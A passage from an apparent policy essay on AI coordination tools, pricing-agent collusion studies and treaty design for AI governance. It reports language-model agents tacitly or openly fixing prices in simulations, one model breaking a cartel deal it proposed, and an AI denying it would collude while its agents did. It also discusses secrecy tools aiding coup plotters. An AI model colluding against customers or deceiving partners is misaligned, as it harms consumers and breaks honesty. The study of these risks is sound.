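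The threat of a price war can explain why neither firm undercuts the other. If both charge the monopoly price, each earns 33.75 a round. A firm could earn about 41 in a single round by cutting its price to about 1.66, but if its rival then charged the competitive price in every later round, the firm would earn at most 22.29 a round. The cut is therefore unprofitable if the chance of another round is always above about 39%. This threat seemed to influence the agents' prices too. When the researchers replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices.

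Real competitors differ from each other more than two copies of one model do. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested how much such differences matter, mostly with agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed "patient" agents to care about long-term profit.

| Sellers in the market | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
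| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| One agent with more market data than the other | 7% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences in patience or data weakened the coordination, but a difference in model size did not. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed. Five sellers nearly restored competition, but three sellers charged even more than two. This is not reassuring about the AI industry, where only a few companies are at the frontier.

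How a seller uses its model also affects prices. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) describes a market where sellers offered identical goods and the cheapest won all the customers, which usually pushes prices close to cost. Agents that saw the full history of rivals' prices and chose a new price every round could still keep prices high. Agents that saw a summary of their own profits, and updated a range of possible prices only every 25 rounds or so, moved towards competitive prices when they played each other.

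All these markets are simulations. But Keppo and colleagues cite a study by Assad and others, which found that pricing algorithms increased real sellers' margins only when all local competitors used them. That fits the finding that similar sellers coordinate more easily, though the algorithms in Assad's study were not necessarily language models.

### Why secrecy makes a cartel stronger

Agents that can talk to each other may not need to signal through prices. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. The models could email each other under pseudonyms and began coordinating prices. Drinks cost $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. As soon as the others agreed, Sol cut its own price to $2.14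 (Reece 2026, quoting TechCrunch).

In another set of business simulations, Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, according to Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*.

Sol's betrayal was good for customers, but better coordination tools could prevent it. A confidential mediator could find a price that every seller accepts and then delete the conversation. A confidential auditor could check each seller's records and report only whether it had cheated. If sellers had to pay a deposit and would lose it after any sale below $2.15, they would have little reason to charge $2.14. Rival developers would need the same three functions to agree on a joint pause and keep to it.

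A joint pause can resemble a cartel. If four AI companies agree to delay their next models, they may reduce a danger to the public, but they also save money on training and can keep selling their current models without fear that a rival will release a better one. A regulator can better judge the companies' motives if it sees the agreement's terms and the reasons for them.

The companies could publish the agreement and the auditor's conclusions while keeping the evidence, such as model code and research plans, confidential to protect legitimate secrets. Keeping the agreement itself secret would mainly protect the companies from everyone else.

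Transparency between competitors can help keep prices high, because sellers who see each other's prices can spot and punish a price cut. Agents in Keppo and colleagues' experiment charged less when one of them had limited data. A competition authority may therefore want full access to sellers' data while limiting what sellers can see about each other.

### Small groups that want to seize power

Forethought warns that some coordination tools could help small cliques gain power and keep it at everyone else's expense. Coup plotters face the same obstacles as people making any other agreement. They have to find each other, agree on who gets what and trust that nobody will back out, all in secret.

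Suppose a plot needs 20 people, and each has a 5% chance of reporting it. The chance that it stays secret is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If a confidential matching tool identified sympathisers before anyone revealed the plan, and this cut each person's chance of reporting it to 1%, the chance of secrecy would rise to about 82%. If AI agents replaced most of the recruits, fewer people could betray the plot. With five people, each with a 5% chance of reporting it, the chance of secrecy would be about 77%.

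The same tool could help opponents of a dictator find each other. Forethought sees no easy answer, because companies and states can use the matching data for surveillance if it is widely available, and criminals can use it to collude if it is completely private.

Another of its ideas, which it calls charter tech, would analyse how an organisation's rules are likely to work in practice and where somebody could abuse them. A legislature could use it to repair a weakness in its constitution, but a group that got the tool first could exploit that weakness. The danger is therefore greater if a few people get the tool early than if everybody gets it at the same time.

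### Remedies and how they can fail

Publishing an AI mediator's code lets outsiders look for hidden instructions, but the code reveals little about what the model learned in training. Publishing the model too would let people test it more thoroughly, but it would also let a cartel retrain a copy to help fix prices.

Competition between mediators would make it harder for one owner to influence every agreement. But each party would prefer a mediator that favours it, and the stronger party might insist on its choice. Competing mediators might also rely on the same few models and share their biases. The pricing experiments suggest that differences in design can matter a great deal, though differences in size may not, so the number of mediators is a poor guide to how independent they are.

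A public or international operator would have less reason than a private company to put profit first, but rival governments would still have to agree on who appoints its staff, who pays for it and who can switch it off. It would probably also need chips and models from companies in one of the rival countries. If every large state could veto its decisions, it might be neutral but unable to act in a crisis.

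Auditors can catch some problems if they test how a tool behaves instead of relying on its answers about itself. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, its answer was no, although agents using GPT-4 had already kept prices high in the researchers' experiment. According to Bichler and colleagues, checking the model and its instructions isn't enough either, because the results also depend on what information the agent receives, how often it acts and whom it faces. An auditor would have to test the whole system against realistic rivals and repeat the tests whenever the owner changed it.

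AI could also strengthen public oversight. Forethought describes a system that compares an institution's public claims with its internal records and sends serious discrepancies to human investigators. Its example of what better oversight might prevent is the British Post Office scandal, in which a faulty computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. However, institutions could falsify the records they submit, and false alarms could ruin the reputation of an honest one. Overseers may also need new laws to get access to enough data.

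Broad access would reduce the head start of rich and well-connected groups, but it would also give the tools to more criminals. It works best for tools that help mainly when many people use them openly, such as one that finds weaknesses in public rules. It is less suited to tools that hide conversations, because would-be cartels could use them too.

### Why Forethought still expects a net benefit

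Forethought thinks that speeding up some versions of these tools would do more good than harm. It argues that competitive pressure may push AI developers to race unless people become much better at coordinating, and that society could also use the tools to organise against cartels and plotters. Some uses, such as transparent facilitation, seem to offer little opportunity for abuse.

The paper also argues that careful developers can improve the result by starting early, because it is "close to inevitable" that somebody will build the tools. This is a good reason to influence how the tools work and who gets them, but a weaker reason to make all of them arrive sooner, because the safeguards may take longer to develop than the tools.

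Forethought calls the balance of harms and benefits an open question and says it isn't yet confident which tools are best to build. Its case is strongest for tools whose workings and results everyone can see. But rival states would benefit most from confidential mediators and auditors, which would also be the most useful tools for cartels and plotters.

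## Acting early, waiting, and ways to do both

A government that hopes to use confidential mediators and auditors with its rivals still has to decide what to do until they are ready.

### When waiting has value

Economists worked out the value of waiting by thinking about land. Suppose a landowner can clear a forest for farming, which is certain to be worth 100. The forest is equally likely to turn out to be worth 200, perhaps because its plants yield valuable genetic information, or 20. If the owner must decide today, they should keep the forest, because its average value is 110. Waiting to learn the forest's value lets the owner keep it if it is worth 200 and clear it if it is worth 20, for an average of 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 100 = 150. The difference of 40 is the option value of waiting. The example simplifies one in the OECD's *Quasi-option value*.

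Fisher (1997) explains in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that postponing a decision has this value only if the owner learns something by waiting and can still choose afterwards. Companies and states will learn more about AI by waiting, but they may no longer have the choice.

The original argument about option value, made in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974), was that uncertainty about environmental damage will often justify limiting the activity that causes it. In AI, the closest equivalent to clearing a forest may be publishing a powerful model's parameters, since nobody can recall the copies. Option value is a reason to delay publication, but it is a reason to delay an agreement only if the agreement would be hard to undo and rivals don't take irreversible steps in the meantime. The OECD describes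 a similar conflict in climate policy, where a government cannot recover what it has spent on cutting emissions, but warming continues while it waits.

Governments may also learn less by waiting than it seems. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, note that the original argument assumed information would arrive with time, whatever the owner did. Governments can learn how capable the next AI models are without negotiating, but they won't find out whether a rival will let inspectors into its data centres until somebody asks. Acting early by halting AI development completely would also limit learning, because researchers learn about the dangers of powerful models partly by building them.

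Climate economists often recommend a hedge, a limited step that reduces the loss if the main plan is wrong. Manne and Richels (1995), in *The Greenhouse Debate*, describe the task as balancing the risks of waiting against those of acting too early. Some later work favours acting early. Pindyck (2020) argues that early emission cuts are valuable as insurance against a possible climate catastrophe. Bauer, Mcisaac and Hallegatte (2024), in *How Delayed Learning about Climate Uncertainty Impacts Decarbonization Investment Strategies*, find that uncertainty and the cost of adjusting quickly together make it cheapest to invest more aggressively. More aggressive investment may also be cheapest for chips that can prove how their owners use them, since these would take years to develop and install.

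### What the chance of a second try is worth

Suppose a full agreement on AI is worth 100. The parties have a 20% chance of reaching it now and would have a 50% chance later, with better tools, if agreement is still possible then. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Trying only now gives a 20% chance of a full agreement. Waiting gives a chance of 50% × w, where w is the chance that the window stays open, so the two options are equal when w is 40%. Parties that try now, and try again later if they fail, have a chance of 20% + 0.8 × 50% × w, which is 36% when w is 40%.

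| Chance that the window stays open | Try only now | Only wait | Try now and again later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20 | 10 | 28 |
| 40% | 20 | 20 | 36 |
| 60% | 20 | 30 | 44 |
| 80% | 20 | 40 | 52 |
| 100% | 20 | 50 | 60 |

Trying twice does best in every row of the table, but only on the assumption that early failure does no harm. A failed attempt might embarrass the leaders who backed it or convince each side that the other is dishonest. If the window has an 80% chance of staying open, waiting is better if an early failure would cut the later chance of success from 50% to below about 31%. If that chance is only 40%, no amount of harm makes waiting better, because waiting is worth only 20.

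Early failure may also be a sign that the parties would fail later. Suppose that whenever they could agree now, they could also agree later. Then, if they fail now, their chance of agreeing later is (50 − 20) / 80 = 37.5%, and trying twice is worth 32 instead of 36 when w is 40%. If the window is certain to stay open, trying twice is worth as much as waiting.

The table also overstates the value of waiting by assuming that a late agreement is worth as much as an early one. If AI has already done some of the damage by then, a late agreement might be worth only 70. The window would then need a 57% chance of staying open for waiting to match trying only now.

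Now suppose the parties have failed to reach a full agreement but could sign a weak one immediately. If signing it would block a full agreement later, they should sign only if the weak agreement is worth more than the 50w they can expect from waiting, which is 20 when w is 40% and 40 when w is 80%.

But many weak deals leave room for a better one, and may even keep the window open. A deal that brings a benefit of 10 in the meantime and raises w from 40% to 60% is worth 10 + 30 = 40. If the deal instead lowers w to 20% because it lets governments claim they have solved the problem, it is worth 10 + 10 = 20, which is no better than waiting.

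### A treaty that started weak

The ozone treaties began with a very weak deal. The Vienna Convention opened for signature in March 1985, as the UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* (1990) records. The WTO describes it as a framework convention, which set no specific controls on ozone-damaging chemicals. The Montreal Protocol added the first limits in 1987. The London Amendment strengthened them in 1990, the year members created a fund for developing countries, according to a timeline from the Australian Department of Agriculture.

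The Montreal Protocol's original 1987 limits would not have been enough. According to NOAA, the US ocean and atmosphere agency, ozone-destroying chlorine in the upper atmosphere would have grown tenfold between 1980 and the mid-2050s without the protocol. The 1987 limits alone would only have delayed high levels by a decade or more. NOAA's projections still showed chlorine growing under the London Amendment, and first showed it falling under the Copenhagen Amendment of 1992. A government could reasonably have called the 1987 limits inadequate if it took them as final, but they led to a treaty that worked.

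The protocol made its controls easy to tighten. It required regular scientific assessments and let members speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical without asking every national parliament to ratify the change, according to the Government of Canada's *Protecting the ozone layer* (2018). The EPA, the American environmental regulator, explains that such an adjustment automatically binds every country that has ratified the protocol. Adding new chemicals takes longer because it requires an amendment. Members agreed on the most recent amendment in October 2016, and it entered into force in January 2019.

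A treaty on AI could copy this design. Members could lower a limit on training computation every year as algorithms improve, without negotiating a new treaty each time. But if developers made models more capable by a method the treaty did not cover, members might need an amendment, and AI can change a lot in two years. The original text should therefore define the restricted activity broadly. States would also have to agree in advance to be bound by later decisions, and a state that expects to be in the lead might refuse.

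The main drawback of starting with a framework is delay. Seven years passed between the Vienna Convention and limits that would have made chlorine levels fall. A framework also doesn't guarantee that members will tighten it later, as the 1992 climate convention shows. Starting with one is more promising if members can already name the first real limit and set a date for negotiating it.

### Reviews, expiry dates and triggers

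A review clause requires members to reconsider an agreement at fixed intervals, while an expiry clause ends it unless they renew it. Both reduce the risk of being stuck with an early mistake. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

An expiry clause can be risky when power is shifting. Suppose two states must both consent to renew an agreement each year, and each is 90% likely to do so, independently of the other. The agreement has an 81% chance of surviving each renewal but only a 35% chance of surviving five. As a renewal date approaches, each side also has reason to stockpile chips in case the other refuses. A review clause that leaves the agreement in force unless both sides vote to change it avoids most of these problems, but makes a bad rule harder to remove.

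Parties that disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous can use an if-then commitment, which takes effect only when AI reaches a stated capability. Suppose a sceptical government sees a 10% chance that AI will reach that capability within five years, and would lose 20 units of value by stopping there. It therefore expects to lose only 2 units by signing. A rival that thinks the danger is close may value the commitment at far more than 2 units, and could offer the sceptic something in return for signing.

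AI companies have already made promises of this kind in their safety frameworks, where a dangerous capability triggers a response such as a report to the authorities, stronger safeguards or a halt to development. But Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, found many of the triggers poorly defined. Anthropic, for example, had not specified which capabilities would put a model in its next risk category, although it expected to build such a model within two years. A company can also rewrite its own framework, whereas changing a treaty would at least require other parties' consent.

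A good trigger is hard to write. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing in advance on what marks the start of an intelligence explosion, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's new code, but writing code is only part of a researcher's job. Two rivals could easily disagree about whether AI had passed that point, especially if one of them would then have to stop.

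Developers also have to notice the capability in time. Hastings-Woodhouse reported that OpenAI's framework called for new tests whenever a model's effective computation doubled. Effective computation counts better algorithms as well as more chips. Anthropic's framework required tests after a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind's after a sixfold one. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated in March 2025 that effective computation was growing more than tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, it doubles in less than four months and grows sixfold in about nine. A developer that relied only on the sixfold rule could therefore reach a dangerous capability several months before its next test. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a generous margin between the capability that developers must report and the one at which they must stop development.

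An if-then commitment is easy to sign, but its full burden falls just when the leading developer has the most to gain by continuing. Inspections and penalties therefore need to be in place before the trigger.

### Bans that buy time

Parties could also ban an activity temporarily while they work out how to govern it. MacAskill and Moorhouse propose that nobody should send probes to settle other star systems, at least for a while or without widespread approval. This would let people first use superintelligence to help decide how to share out the stars.

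This ban would prevent something irreversible and sacrifice very little. Less than a minute of the Sun's energy output could accelerate ten billion one-kilogram probes to 99% of the speed of light, and others might be unable to catch the probes. The probes would need about 30 billion years to reach most of the galaxies within range, so a twenty-year delay would be trivial.

A ban on large AI training runs would require a bigger sacrifice, since people would lose some of the medical and economic benefits of better AI while it lasted. It could also lead to a sudden jump in the size of training runs afterwards. The raw computation in notable frontier training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010. If developers kept expanding their data centres at that rate during a two-year ban, they could start training runs about 20 times as large the day it ended. The parties could also limit new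 data centres, or raise the permitted size of training runs in steps, but either measure would require inspections for longer.

The ban also needs a condition for ending it. A fixed date is clear but may come before anyone has solved the problem. Requiring researchers to show first that the next models are safe is closer to what the parties want, but could make the ban permanent if safety can't be proven. Developers who fear that would have more reason to oppose a short ban.

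### Inspection research without a treaty

Governments can develop ways to check compliance with an agreement before they reach one. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends this in a study of how the American government might run a single national project to build AI as capable as people. She takes no position on whether such a project is a good idea, but wants its leaders to keep the option of abandoning the race if they conclude they cannot win it safely. Leaving the race would be much easier if inspectors already knew how to check that China had stopped too.

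She suggests putting the verification work in a Department of Energy national laboratory, outside the secret AI project. Researchers there would need less strict security clearances and could work with other countries. They would study inspections and energy monitoring as well as new chips. She cites an estimate that compelling prototypes of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees would take about 18 months of concerted work.

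Rivals have collaborated on such research before. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested seismic methods for checking compliance with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limits the size of underground nuclear tests. They had signed the treaty in 1974, but it did not take effect until 1990. So the experiment is better evidence that joint research can help rescue a stalled agreement than that it can start a new one.

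Verification research probably requires the least sacrifice of these hedges. It restricts nobody's AI development and remains useful whether the parties agree next year or in ten years. But potential cheats may learn from it what inspectors look for, and it doesn't slow a race by itself.

### The case for building the tools now

Governments and charities could also speed up the development of AI mediators, forecasting tools and other coordination tools. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Forethought argues that speeding up a protective technology by even a few months could matter, because it might then arrive before the danger it addresses.

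The earlier model gives a rough estimate of the value of getting better tools sooner. Suppose the window is equally likely to close at any time in a two-year period, and the tools will arrive when 40% of that period remains. The chance that the window is still open when they arrive is 40%. If they arrive three months earlier, that chance rises to 52.5%, and the value of trying now and again later rises from 36 to 41.

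Developers can work on coordination tools without anyone's permission, whereas delaying a dangerous technology often requires wide agreement. They could collect examples of good negotiations for training or build tests that show which mediator does best. They could also persuade AI companies to reserve computing power for these uses. In Forethought's sketch of AI arbitration, an AI and human arbitrators decide the same real disputes, but only the human decisions count. After a few hundred cases, people could judge how far to trust the AI.

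But a tool for rivals is useful only if they agree to use it. If one country builds a mediator alone, the other may refuse to share any information with it. Work on verification and confidential mediation may therefore benefit from starting more slowly, with both sides taking part.

Some of this work will also be wasted. Forethought expects better AI to make some current projects obsolete, and accepts that people should sometimes wait and do the work later, when it will take less effort. Software that makes up for a weak model may be useful only until the next model comes out. Data, tests and users' trust should last longer, and better models alone may not provide them.

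### Faster AI, busy markets and new excuses

Work on coordination tools could speed up AI in general. Forethought notes that a good test tends to speed up progress on whatever it measures. A public test of negotiating skill might help a company build a more persuasive sales agent, or attract investment that pays for larger models. If a project brings the tools forward by three months but makes the window close a month earlier, it gains only two months.

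This objection applies more strongly to training better delegates than to improving chip registers or helping courts recognise AI arbitration, because the last two add little to what models can do. MacAskill and Moorhouse even suggest that some general acceleration now could be useful, because it would use up algorithmic improvements that could otherwise all arrive during the most dangerous period, and so slow progress then. But it would also bring that period closer, which isn't worth it if negotiations are the bottleneck.

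Another objection is that companies will build the tools anyway. Forethought partly agrees, and finds it hard to imagine anyone bringing an important application forward by decades. Extra effort might speed up a product with obvious commercial value by only weeks or a few months, but it might speed up one with few paying customers by many months or even years. Businesses already have reason to buy an agent that negotiates with suppliers, but hardly anyone except a government needs a device that proves a data centre is obeying a treaty. Public money should therefore go mainly to tools with few paying customers.

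The most serious objection is that promising better tools gives governments and companies an excuse to wait, as the promise of carbon removal may have done in climate policy. In the model, getting the tools three months earlier raises the expected value from 36 to 41 if the parties still try for an agreement now. If they wait instead, the value falls to about 26. The tools would have to arrive nearly eight months earlier for waiting alone to match the original 36.

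Governments could reduce this danger by setting a date for action that does not depend on the tools. They might agree that inspectors will start counting chips in 2028, whether or not guarantee devices are ready, and that the devices will replace some of the inspections once both sides trust them.
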